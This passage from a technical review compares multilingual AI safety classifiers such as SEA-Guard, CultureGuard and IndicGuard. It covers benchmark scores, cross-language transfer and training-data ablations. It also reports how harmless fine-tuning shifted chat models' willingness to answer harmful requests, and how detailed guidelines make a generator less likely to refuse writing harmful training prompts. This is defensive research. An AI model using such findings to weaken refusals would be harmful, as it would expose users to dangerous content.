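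|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 68.3 → 71.7 | 67.8 → 72.7 | 62.9 → 71.3 |
| VLGuard, prompts | 81.1 → 87.3 | 73.5 → 88.4 | 77.4 → 81.0 |
| VLGuard, responses | 72.6 → 70.1 | 67.0 → 69.1 | 65.7 → 67.1 |
| MSSBench chat, prompts | 50.0 → 51.2 | 50.0 → 52.1 | 50.1 → 51.8 |
| MSSBench chat, responses | 57.2 → 69.1 | 55.6 → 72.4 | 70.0 → 71.6 |
| MSSBench household tasks, prompts | 50.3 → 62.0 | 50.2 → 57.4 | 51.0 → 53.1 |
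| MSSBench household tasks, responses | 57.2 → 59.7 | 55.6 → 61.0 | 53.9 → 59.6 |

The best SEA-Guard model beat the best of six general models in six of the seven settings. The guards also outscored their own backbones in 20 of 21 cases, though some of those gains are too small to mean much. On MSSBench chat prompts, scores of 50 to 52 suggest that the models were performing at about chance level both before and after training.

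The larger gains show that the guards could still use their image processing well enough to judge safety, but not that it was undamaged. Better judgement of harm could raise the scores even if the models had become slightly worse at recognising what was in a picture. Testing them on ordinary picture questions before and after training would show whether their recognition had declined.

This is also not clear evidence about LoRA. In their training appendix, Tasawong and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning on 870,000 examples per language at a learning rate of 0.000005. They mention no adapters, rank or alpha, which suggests they trained all the weights.

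### Research on forgetting outside guards

Guard builders have published little about forgetting, so the best evidence comes from models trained for other tasks. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on code or mathematics and tested them during training on common sense and school science. Models trained with LoRA generally forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, but they also learned less of the new material. With either method, the losses tended to grow as training continued.

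Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights by breaking each weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. LoRA often added strong directions that were almost unrelated to any in the original matrix. They called these "intruder dimensions". Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing directions. When they weakened the intruder dimensions after training, the model recovered some of its earlier ability and lost little performance on the new task. A low-rank update can therefore do more damage than the small number of weights it trains would suggest.

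The later *Optimizer-Model Consistency* showed that a comparison at one fixed learning rate can't establish which method forgets less. The size of the effect in guards is also uncertain. Guards are usually trained on far less text than a model learning to program, and the tests of forgetting were in English, so a guard could pass them all and still have become worse at Burmese.

### Harmless training in nine languages

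Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested several languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They studied chat models, not guards, and asked whether LoRA training on harmless text changes how often a model agrees to harmful requests.

The researchers checked 1,000 ordinary English questions and answers for anything related to safety, then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They trained six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on each of the nine versions. For each combination of model and language, they used three random seeds and did separate runs of one and three passes through the data. Including the original models and some extra runs, the study covered 357 models.

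The researchers measured safety with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language used for training. Native speakers reviewed the translated requests. The researchers machine-translated the models' answers into English where necessary, and a separate model judged whether each answer complied with the request. The table shows the share of harmful requests that three of the models answered, before and after one pass of training.

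| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same test |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
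| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same test |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training on the same harmless material could make one model more willing to help with harmful requests and another less willing. The direction also varied between languages within one model. After training on Hindi, Llama 3.2 1B answered more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi, so testing it only in Hindi would have made it look safer.

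The larger models usually changed less. Gemma 3 4B, IndicGuard's backbone, hardly changed in English after English training, but after Portuguese training it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

A lower rate of compliance with harmful requests doesn't always mean a model has become safer. Qwen3 0.6B also became less likely to answer ordinary requests, so its apparent improvement in safety may partly reflect a general decline in ability.

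Harmful answers did not consistently rise or fall with general ability, which Hawkins and colleagues measured with TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge. Gemma 3 1B gave more harmful answers when its scores were higher, while Llama 3.2 1B gave more when its scores were lower. After training on Irish, Gemma and Qwen became much better at predicting Irish text, but Llama became much worse. Poor data may explain part of this, since reviewers judged 17 percent of sampled Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2 percent in any other language.

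The training settings were fairly aggressive, with α/r set to 8, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with α/r at 2, the same multiplier as IndicGuard's but with a higher learning rate. Most of the changes became smaller. After English training, Gemma 3 1B answered 44.1 percent of the harmful English requests, compared with 65.5 percent with the stronger setting, while Llama 3.2 1B rose only from its original 34.5 percent to 35.0. When Llama was trained on Hindi, its compliance in Hindi rose slightly, to 25.3 percent, whereas the stronger setting had lowered it to 13.7. Hawkins and colleagues reasonably conclude that the drift does not depend on one choice of settings, but these results show that the settings affect its size and sometimes its direction.

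These changes matter a great deal to anyone who leaves a guard adapter on, or merges it into the backbone, and then uses the same model for chat. Builders who use the guard only for its verdicts can ignore most of them, because it never answers the user. Guard training data contains many harmful requests, so it could affect a chat model's refusals quite differently than harmless text does. Published tests of SEALGuard, CultureGuard and IndicGuard do not cover using the guard model for chat.

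At each layer of the models, the researchers also subtracted the average vector for 44 ordinary requests from the average for 44 harmful ones, which gives a direction that separates the two kinds. They then measured how far training had moved this direction in a layer about four fifths of the way through the model.

In five of the six models, English training moved the direction furthest, yet the model often refused about as much as before. Training in other languages often moved it less but changed behaviour more. These patterns are tentative because there are only nine trained versions of each model to compare, but they suggest that a small internal change doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. A builder therefore can't assume that a light LoRA update has left refusals unchanged.

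## Language ablations: how far training carries to languages left out

The same adapter processes every language, so training a guard in Hindi can change how it classifies Nepali text. Researchers measure this effect by leaving some languages out of the safety training and then testing the guard on them. If it performs about as well on those languages as on the ones used in training, most of what it learned probably applies to both groups.

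Fully measuring transfer to a left-out language requires three scores in that language: the backbone's score before fine-tuning, the guard's score after training on other languages, and the score of a guard that also trained on the left-out language. If these were 60, 75 and 80, transfer would account for 15 points of the 20-point gain from training on all the languages. Most studies report only the second score, which could be high just because the backbone was already good at the task. The left-out languages are also usually missing only from the safety training, since the backbone's pretraining data included some text in them.

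### CultureGuard with two to twelve languages

Joshi and colleagues trained five versions of CultureGuard, each on more languages than the last. They tested each version in 17 languages, on their own test set and on PolyGuard's. The scores are average harmful-F1.

| Training languages | Languages added | Test languages left out | CultureGuard prompts | CultureGuard responses | PolyGuard prompts |
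|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | English, Hindi | 15 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 70.7 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese | 13 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 78.6 |
| 6 | Spanish, Chinese | 11 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 |
| 9 | German, French, Thai | 8 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| 12 | Italian, Korean, Dutch | 5 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 79.0 |

Most of the gain came when the number of training languages rose from two to four. But the average includes the training languages, so it could rise without any transfer to the languages left out. Adding languages may also have added data, because each language has its own translated copy of the dataset, roughly 40,000 items, and Joshi and colleagues don't report holding the total fixed.

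The left-out languages have no separate scores, but the averages give some idea of them. Training on four languages instead of two raised the average by 5.2 points, or 88 points summed over the 17 languages. Suppose the two-language guard was as weak in Arabic and Japanese, the two added languages, as NVIDIA's English-trained guard, which scored 56.5 and 50.0. Raising both to about 85 would account for only 64 of the 88 points. The other 24 would have to come from the remaining 15 languages, 13 of which were still left out of training.

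The nine-language version allows a closer estimate of the gap between trained and left-out languages. If this version is the finished guard, which averaged 85.2 on its nine training languages, the eight left-out languages must have averaged about 84.7, a gap of about 0.5 points. If the team instead used an earlier version of its data, the gap would be about 1.3 points. Either way, the guard did nearly as well in languages it hadn't trained on.

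Joshi and colleagues conclude that a moderately diverse set of languages is enough, and their results support this, possibly because English, Hindi, Arabic and Japanese use four different writing systems, which makes it harder for a guard to associate "unsafe" with one script. The small changes after four languages are probably noise, since the response scores move up and down by about a point and the team reports no repeated runs.

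Adding languages doesn't always help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained harm-detecting probes on ten languages instead of English alone. On one test of harmful inputs, the average ROC-AUC across four model families fell by 0.006, with one family improving and three getting worse.

### Six languages left out of IndicGuard

Bramhecha and colleagues tested IndicGuard in six languages that were not in its training data.

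| Language | Prompt F1 | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 11 training languages | 0.880 | 0.885 |
| Nepali | 0.839 | 0.843 |
| Assamese | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Maithili | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Sanskrit | 0.791 | 0.816 |
| Dogri | 0.769 | 0.805 |
| Konkani | 0.753 | 0.781 |

In the languages left out of training, prompt F1 fell by 8 points on average, with drops of 11 points in Dogri and nearly 13 in Konkani. The paper describes the loss as marginal, at about 4 to 8 percent, which is right for Nepali but not for Dogri or Konkani.

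Bramhecha and colleagues may have averaged F1 differently in the two sets of scores. They give the safe and unsafe classes equal weight in the left-out languages, but say they weight the classes by size in the training languages. The difference probably matters little, because accuracy in Konkani was 75.2 percent, almost the same as the F1.

The choice of baseline matters more. An appendix table reports an average prompt F1 of only 0.846 in the training languages for what appears to be the same guard. Compared with that average, F1 would be less than a point lower in Nepali and about 9 points lower in Konkani.

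In the same appendix, Bramhecha and colleagues also report training a separate guard for each of the 11 languages. These guards averaged 0.844 on prompts. Training one guard on all the languages together, with about eleven times as much data, raised the average by only 0.002. Adding translated copies of the examples did little for a language that already had its own copy, so the variety of languages may have helped CultureGuard more than the number of examples.

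Some kinds of harm were harder to classify than others. The next table shows average F1 in the training languages and the six left-out languages.

| Type of item | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.867 → 0.778 | 0.869 → 0.799 |
| Culture-specific | 0.852 → 0.778 | 0.825 → 0.742 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.923 → 0.848 | 0.936 → 0.886 |

Culture-specific items scored lower than jailbreaks in all six languages, but they were already harder in the training languages. Both types lost about 7 points on prompts. Culture-specific items clearly transferred worse only on responses, where they lost 8 points and jailbreaks lost 5. Bramhecha and colleagues attribute the weakness on culture-specific items to local vocabulary. Jailbreaks may be easier because role-play scripts and other familiar tricks remain recognisable in translation.

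On prompts, IndicGuard's lead over CultureGuard averaged 6.6 points in the nine Indian languages that CultureGuard wasn't trained on, compared with 5.6 in Hindi and 3.1 in English. The lack of training in those nine languages therefore seems to have lowered CultureGuard's scores there by about 1 point if Hindi is the reference, or 3.5 if English is.

### A LoRA guard compared with its backbone

Bramhecha and colleagues didn't test the original Gemma model in the left-out languages, so IndicGuard's scores there could reflect ability that Gemma already had. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report a baseline for each language in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using the same twelve languages as the largest CultureGuard version, and compared the resulting guard with the original model on LinguaSafe, a multilingual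 safety test.

| Language | In safety training | Gemma | Guard | Gain in F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 70.4 | 71.3 | 0.9 |
| Korean | yes | 67.4 | 68.9 | 1.5 |
| Arabic | yes | 66.0 | 69.1 | 3.1 |
| Chinese | yes | 70.2 | 74.1 | 3.9 |
| Thai | yes | 66.2 | 71.0 | 4.8 |
| Russian | no | 68.9 | 72.2 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | no | 67.6 | 71.9 | 4.3 |

Russian and Vietnamese gained an average of 3.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the five training languages. This is the most direct evidence of transfer with LoRA, because Gemma's existing abilities can't explain the gain. But it covers only two languages, and both have far more text online than Konkani or Dogri.

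### CREST and its 13 training languages

Bansal and Mishra (2025) tested more distant languages in *CREST*. They call their guard parameter-efficient because it is small, but they trained all its weights instead of using LoRA. Their results therefore show how safety training transfers between languages in general and can't be credited to low-rank adapters.

Their backbone was XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages, in versions with 279 and 560 million parameters. They chose the training languages as follows:

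1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages.
2. XLM-R turned each prompt into a vector, and they averaged the vectors for each language.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted the 100 averages into eight groups of nearby languages.
4. They picked one or two languages with plenty of text from each group, 13 in total.
5. They translated the 30,000 training examples of Aegis 2.0 into the chosen languages and trained XLM-R with a classification head.

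The evaluation used six English test sets machine-translated into 11 languages that were not in the safety training. The table gives the larger model's average F1 over the six sets and its F1 on Aegis alone.

| Language | Six-test average | Aegis only |
|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 82.6 |
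| Sinhala | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 80.5 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 80.2 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 78.3 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 78.0 |

The 11 languages score only 1.6 points below English on average across the six test sets. But three of the sets, HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam2k, contain only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower their scores. The guard scored higher in Javanese than in English on all three and lower on Aegis, which also has safe prompts. This could happen if the guard flagged both harmful and safe prompts more often in Javanese.

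On Aegis alone, the average gap from English is 3.9 points and the largest is 7.3. That is still good transfer, especially for such a small model. The larger XLM-R scored higher than the smaller one by an average of 3.3 points in the 11 languages and by 2.6 points in English.

Bansal and Mishra say that CREST supports 100 languages, but for most of these they assume that a language behaves like others in its group. They also did not compare their 13 languages with 13 picked at random, so it's unclear how much the clustering contributed.

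Chat models can show similar transfer when they learn to refuse harmful requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the safety training covered 44 languages and the test covered 60. After training, attacks succeeded at most 1.2 percentage points more often in the 16 left-out languages than in the others.

### What decides how well training transfers

Training a guard in one language helps it classify text in related languages, and in distant ones too. Bansal and Mishra trained one guard on Hindi and another on Chinese, then tested both guards in six Indic languages and six East and Southeast Asian ones.

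| Training language | Indic languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Training on a language from the same group added 3.6 points in the Indic languages and less than 1 point in the others. Training on both gave the highest averages, but on Aegis it did no better than training on the closer language alone. Part of the apparent benefit may again come from the classifier flagging more prompts.

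The backbone also needs to handle the training language well. Across 15 Indic languages, a guard trained on Hindi averaged 85.6, compared with 84.8 for Kannada and 78.0 for Sindhi. Hindi has the most text of the three and Sindhi the least. The Sindhi guard scored 85.6 in Sindhi itself, so it had learned the task but transferred it poorly. The Hindi guard scored 86.1 in Sindhi without any Sindhi training, and 83.9 in Assamese, where a guard trained on Assamese scored 84.7.

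For Assamese and Sindhi, machine-translated training data added little to what Hindi training had already provided. Better data in either language might have added more.

The evidence on script is weaker. Bansal and Mishra report steadier scores for languages in the Latin alphabet, such as Galician and Slovenian. On Aegis, however, the larger model averaged 81.1 in the six left-out languages with Latin script and 81.6 in the five without it. Icelandic scored lowest, although it uses Latin script. Bansal and Mishra suggest that its complex word forms make the model split words into many small pieces.

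IndicGuard's results also suggest that sharing a script with the training languages and being closely related to one of them don't ensure good transfer. Nepali and Konkani are both usually written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, which were in the training data. Konkani is also closely related to Marathi, yet the classifier scored almost 9 points lower on Konkani prompts than on Nepali ones. Gemma's pretraining data probably included much more Nepali than Konkani, which could explain the gap, though none of these studies measures the effect of pretraining text separately. Poorer translation into Konkani could also explain it.

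Relatedness, script and pretraining text probably all matter because they affect how similarly the backbone represents the same sentence in two languages. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measured this directly with a score for each layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

U = average cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), for i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the vector for an English sentence, lᵢ the vector for its translation, and lⱼ the vector for the translation of a different sentence. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. U is high when translations resemble each other more than unrelated sentences do. U peaked at layer 57 of 81 for 53 natural languages.

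Verma and colleagues then trained a small classifier on that layer's vectors, using about half of the languages and leaving the Llama model unchanged. They also included 20 ciphers, such as English with its letters shifted along the alphabet. U was much lower for the ciphers than for natural languages, and accuracy was 73 percent rather than 86 percent. These averages include languages and ciphers the classifier trained on, but they fit the idea that a classifier transfers best when the backbone already gives translations similar vectors.

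They fine-tuned a version of PolyGuard with LoRA on the same languages, and their classifier also beat it on unseen ones. PolyGuard's backbone has about a tenth as many parameters, so this isn't a fair comparison of training methods.

### What translated tests hide

Nearly all these comparisons translate the same prompts into each language. This keeps the subject matter constant, but the guard only has to recognise familiar harms in new words. A request that breaks a taboo known only in Georgia would not appear in a translated English test. Zhao and colleagues used no machine translation to build BabelSafe because it often loses local expressions and cultural meaning.

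Translation errors can raise or lower the scores. A bad Konkani translation may be unclear even to a Konkani speaker, so a guard's mistake on it would be weak evidence of poor transfer. Bramhecha and colleagues don't explain how they made the test sets for their six left-out languages, so bad translations are hard to rule out. Machine translation may also preserve English phrasing that a native speaker wouldn't use, which could make the prompts easier for a guard trained on other translations.

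Bansal and Mishra also tested CREST on two datasets with region-specific safety labels. The larger version scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, which covers Indic languages, but only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope. The smaller version scored 69.4 on Cultural Kaleidoscope despite doing worse than the larger one on the translated tests, so choosing between them by translated scores would have meant using the weaker version for that dataset.

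Tests written in the original language also have limits as measures of transfer. Kumar and colleagues report that PolyGuard caught 65 percent of toxic texts in Ukrainian, a language left out of its training, but only 46 percent of toxic tweets in Thai, which was included. This doesn't show that training on Thai was useless, because the two datasets contain different material. A fair comparison would use the same Thai tweets to test two guards, one trained with Thai examples and one without.

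## Data ablations: how many local examples, and of what kind

SEALGuard was trained on about 1,480 prompts in each of its ten languages, all translated from English. For SEA-Guard, a later guard for much of the same region, Tasawong and colleagues generated about 870,000 examples per language, nearly 600 times as many. The two figures are compatible because the examples served different purposes.

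SEALGuard's examples taught the model to read a policy, recognise familiar harms such as a request for a weapon, and answer "unsafe". The backbone had already learned what a weapon was. SEA-Guard's examples also had to teach regional norms. During the new year festival of Songkran, for instance, people bathe images of the Buddha at the start of the celebrations in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so the Burmese practice would be inappropriate in a Thai context. Translated prompts about bombs would not teach a model this, however many there were, and learning this custom does little to help it with others. The amount of data a builder needs therefore depends on whether the data has to teach only the task or regional norms as well.

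### Learning the task

Alderete and colleagues provide a learning curve for the first job. They scored their small English classifiers on the Aegis test prompts at four points during training. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 50 is chance.

| Model | Untrained | 4,000 examples | 8,000 | 12,000 | 29,095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 51.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 82.6 |
| Encoder, head, full fine-tuning | 51.5 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
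| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 48.0 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 48.0 | 77.8 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 82.7 |

The LoRA encoder gained 28 points from the first 4,000 examples and only 3 more from the next 25,000. The dip at 12,000 is much smaller than the usual difference between two runs.

The curve probably understates what 4,000 examples can do. Each score comes from a checkpoint partway through a single pass over the data, so at 4,000 examples the model had received only 250 updates. Pilot runs suggested it needed about 750. A builder with only 4,000 examples can train on them several times, but this experiment did not include such a run. The later examples also add less new material than their number suggests, because the full set of 29,095 examples has only 23,076 distinct prompts.

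Training on answers that include reasons may partly make up for having fewer examples. The decoder that learned to give reasons scored 80.3 after 8,000 examples, while the verdict-only decoder scored 78.7 after all 29,095, or 80.4 with a better learning rate. A larger model can write the reasons, so people only have to label the 8,000 prompts.

For an older guard, *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA adapters on a similar amount of data. They used 11,000 labelled examples, out of 26,541 they had collected by then for the forerunner of the Aegis 2.0 dataset. One of their backbones was Meta's first Llama Guard, so the results show what that much data can change in a model that has already had safety training.

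On the Aegis test set, the new training raised Llama Guard's AUPRC only from 93.0 to 94.1, but its F1 rose from 62 to 85. The guard could already rank unsafe items above safe ones, and it mostly learned this dataset's threshold for calling an item unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a second version on the same examples, counting ambiguous items as safe instead of unsafe. Its AUPRC was again 94.1, but its F1 was 76, so how ambiguous items were labeled mattered a good deal even with the number of examples fixed. Moving a threshold may take far fewer than 11,000 examples, but the team did not test smaller sets.

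All of this evidence concerns general harms, and most of it is in English. It makes SEALGuard's 1,480 prompts per language seem less surprising, especially since there were 14,800 examples of the same task across the ten languages.

### What each part of CultureGuard's data added

Joshi and colleagues built CultureGuard's training data in stages and trained a guard at each stage. The table gives the average harmful-F1 over eight sets of test scores in up to nine languages. The first row shows NVIDIA's earlier guard, which has the same backbone.

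| Training data | Average harmful-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 64.22 | |
| Translated data | 81.69 | +17.47 |
| with cultural adaptation | 82.78 | +1.09 |
| with synthetic jailbreaks | 83.12 | +0.34 |
| with quality filtering | 84.17 | +1.05 |

The version with translated data accounts for 17.5 of the 20 points, but part of that gain comes from some filtering it already included. The starting point is also unusually low, because the English-only guard did worse on non-English prompts than the untrained backbone. On CultureGuard's own test prompts, the version with translated data scored 21 points higher than the English-only guard but only 7 points higher than the untrained backbone. The 7-point gain is a better measure of what translated data adds, since much of the rest comes from avoiding the damage done by English-only training.

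Cultural adaptation added about 1 point, but there is little sign in the individual test results that the guard learned much about culture. About four fifths of the gain came from two tests, PolyGuard's prompts (up 4.0) and XSafety (up 3.0). On RTP-LX, which Joshi and colleagues describe as a test of culturally specific toxic content, the score fell by 0.5. On their own test, which includes culturally adapted items, it rose by 0.7 for prompts and 0.1 for responses.

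The way the team made the data may explain this. They kept only adapted prompts whose safety label hadn't changed, which removed labelling mistakes but also any prompt that is acceptable in one country and offensive in another. Prompts of that kind would teach a local norm. The remaining prompts mostly describe familiar harms with new names, foods or festivals. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the team noticed that the adapting model sometimes returned a prompt unchanged. They acknowledge that a fixed list of harm categories may miss harms specific to one culture.

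Jailbreak data helped mainly with jailbreaks, which the eight-score average barely reflects, so the small average gain understates the benefit. On a separate jailbreak test, the guard's score rose from 88.5 to 91.5 for prompts and from 92.0 to 94.6 for responses. On CultureGuard's ordinary test responses, the score fell by 1 point.

Quality filtering removed translations that were poor or that changed an English guard's verdict. All of the gain came from four of the five public test sets (XSafety, RTP-LX, MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming), where scores rose by between 1.3 and 4.2 points. The four scores on CultureGuard's and PolyGuard's own tests hardly changed on average. Cleaner data may have improved the guard's judgement, or it may only have made the guard more likely to answer "unsafe". The latter alone would raise the scores on three of the four improved sets, because all their non-English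 items are harmful. Joshi and colleagues don't report false alarms, which would help to show which explanation is right.

They also report only one score per version, so differences of about a point could be due to chance, but the translation gain is far too large to be explained that way.

### Whether IndicGuard's ablation varied the data

Bramhecha and colleagues describe an ablation that starts with general training data, then adds cultural examples and finally jailbreaks. But the scores in their main text come from testing one finished guard model on different subsets of the test items. For example, prompt F1 rises from 0.865 to 0.880 when the subset includes jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are the easiest items in the test, with an F1 of 0.92, so this increase doesn't show that training on them helps.

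Two tables in the appendix compare guards trained on different data. Across all languages together, adding cultural examples to the general ones made practically no difference. F1 went from 0.8204 to 0.8212 on prompts and from 0.7849 to 0.7840 on responses.

The per-language scores in the same tables are slightly less favorable to cultural data. F1 fell in all eleven languages after the cultural examples were added, by an average of 0.4 points on prompts and 1.2 on responses. However, these scores can't come from the same guard and test as the overall figures, because the general-data guard's overall accuracy on prompts is 81.9 percent, which is below its lowest accuracy in any single language, 84.4 percent. The per-language scores may come from guards trained separately on each language, or from different test items, so the drop is weak evidence against cultural data.

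These cultural examples may well have little effect, because they are machine translations of CultureGuard's Hindi data. A Tamil guard is therefore trained on Tamil text whose content was adapted for Hindi speakers, and the examples leave out the cases where culture changed the label.

### How SEA-Guard's examples were made

Tasawong and colleagues wanted examples that began with a regional situation instead of an English prompt. They generated them as follows:

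1. Software picks a country, a topic, a kind of request and a target label (safe, sensitive or harmful), favouring combinations that have few examples so far. The lists contain seven countries, eight kinds of request and 53 topics, including food, ghosts, elections and the lottery.
2. A language model expands this short order into a detailed guideline, much like the instructions for a human annotator. The guideline should make the prompts more varied, and it makes the next model less likely to refuse to write harmful ones.
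3. Gemma-SEA-LION, a 27-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages, writes each prompt in English and in a local language. It does so in the voice of six people: a foreigner in the country and locals from five generations. Other steps paraphrase the prompts and check that the meaning has stayed the same.
4. Four language models each write a response.
5. A model judges the safety of each prompt and response ten times, reasoning afresh each time.
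6. Similar repeated checks confirm the country, the topic and the kind of request. The software drops a prompt if its judged label differs from the target, if it has the wrong cultural context, or if both the topic and the kind of request are wrong.

For the fifth step, the model chooses among five levels of harm, which count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average over the ten judgements is the harm score:

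h = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

Items with h below 0.33 are labelled "safe", those above 0.66 "harmful", and the rest "sensitive". For example, if three judgements are 0.5, four are 0.75 and three are 1, then h is 0.75 and the item is labelled harmful. Labelling an item this way takes more than a hundred times as long as a single quick verdict, which is acceptable for making training data but too slow for a live guard.

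The checking is necessary because the generated guidelines can be wrong. In one guideline, on sensitive questions about religious food rules in Singapore, an example for the most offensive category is someone planning a Vesak Day buffet who asks for a main course that respects Buddhist dietary practices. Most people would call that request considerate. If the ten judgements agree with them, the software drops the prompt because it doesn't match its target label.

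On prompts asking for content that breaks Southeast Asian taboos, the labelling model's AUPRC with ten judgements was 68.2 in English and 65.4 in the regional languages. These figures are low partly because the test contains few harmful items, but many of the model's labels could still be wrong. Generating more examples and labelling them with the same model would reproduce its mistakes.

### What native speakers found in the data

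Thirty-two native speakers each reviewed 100 of the generated examples. They rated 79.5 percent as high quality. Another 12.3 percent had awkward writing but a correct label, and 8.2 percent were poor in both writing and labelling.

Tasawong and colleagues say that most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the model sometimes mixed in Thai and English, so the average understates how serious the problem was in that language. Only four of the 32 reviewers were Burmese. If those four reviewed 400 of the 3,200 examples, and more than half of the roughly 264 poor examples were among them, then at least a third of the Burmese examples were poor. The automatic checks for country, topic and kind of request could not detect this, because they used only the English version of each prompt and applied the result to the local version.

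Replacing native writers with generated data works least well in languages the generating model handles badly, and safety classifiers for those languages probably need good examples the most.

The 870,000 figure also overstates how many separate situations the data covers. For one country, the lists allow 8 × 53 × 3 = 1,272 combinations of request, topic and label. If each local language belongs to one country, that comes to about 680 examples per combination. Many of these share a guideline, paraphrase one another or differ only in the response, though they still contain far more local detail than translated prompts do.

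### From 200,000 examples to a million

Tasawong and colleagues trained guards on 200,000 to one million examples per language. AUPRC did not rise steadily between 200,000 and 600,000 examples, but it improved substantially at one million. Guards trained on 200,000 were still competitive on average. They chose the largest set because they believed smaller ones covered rare, local and adversarial cases poorly.

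This learning curve has an odd shape, since each increase in data usually helps less than the one before. Tasawong and colleagues suggest that noise builds up at the intermediate sizes. Training length is another possible cause. The final guards made one pass through their data, and if the guards in the size study did the same, those trained on the largest set received five times as many updates as those trained on the smallest. The gain at one million examples could then come partly from longer training, which a builder with 200,000 examples could get by making more passes.

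Random variation in training seems a less likely explanation, because three runs of the final recipe differed by less than 0.2 points. But those runs used the same data. A different random selection of 400,000 examples might have given a different result, and the study doesn't report trying one.

The choice of backbone may matter as much as the amount of data in this range. The team also trained several other models, including Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3, on 100,000 examples. They say that only the backbones they selected did well on the test sets, but they give no scores for the others. Selecting backbones by their test results also slightly inflates the finished guards' scores.

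The study's other result concerns which examples to keep. Generated safety data often has obvious patterns, with harmless prompts phrased as questions and harmful ones as commands. To remove the most predictable examples, the researchers used a bag-of-words classifier, which looks only at which words appear and ignores their order. Each word v gets a weight for its link with a label y:

w = p(v, y) log [p(v, y) / (p(v) p(y))]

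The weight is positive when the word and the label appear together more often than by chance, and common words count for more. In each round, the software removes the 0.2 percent of examples that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence, then recalculates the weights. Going from one million examples to 870,000 takes about 70 rounds.

The guard trained without those 130,000 examples had about the same average score as the one trained on the full million. The researchers don't report a comparison with removing 130,000 examples at random, so it is less clear that the word test chose them well. The filter takes so little compute that any builder could try it. It would probably remove a much larger share of SEALGuard's training data, where safe and unsafe prompts come from different sources.

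SEA-Guard's study of dataset size provides little evidence about LoRA in particular, because the team appears to have trained all the weights. The study also starts at 200,000 examples, far more than most communities could write by hand.

### When general data gets in the way

In preliminary experiments, Tasawong and colleagues found that adding an existing general safety dataset to their regional examples made SEA-Guard worse on cultural content, so they left it out. The finished guards still did well on general tests, presumably because their backbones could already detect common harms.

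The team attributes the loss to a shift in the training data towards general topics. If that is the whole cause, a builder could fix it by repeating the regional examples more often during training. The loss would be harder to fix if the general and regional datasets follow conflicting policies. For example, a general dataset may label a joke about a monk as safe while the regional data labels it harmful, so the guard has to learn opposite verdicts for similar prompts. The paper doesn't report the size of the loss or how much general data the team added, so we can't tell which explanation is better.

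CultureGuard's jailbreak step suggests a similar trade-off, since the guard improved on jailbreaks but lost a point on ordinary responses. In both cases, the mix of examples seems to matter as well as the number, so a builder should test general and regional prompts separately after adding each set of examples.

### A small classifier for Singapore

Singapore's LionGuard classifiers need less data because they focus on one country and on Singlish, an everyday English that mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil words. Foo and Khoo (2025) report in *LionGuard* that their classifier outperformed widely used moderation services on Singlish by at least 14 percent at separating safe from unsafe text, and by up to 51 percent at identifying the type of harm.

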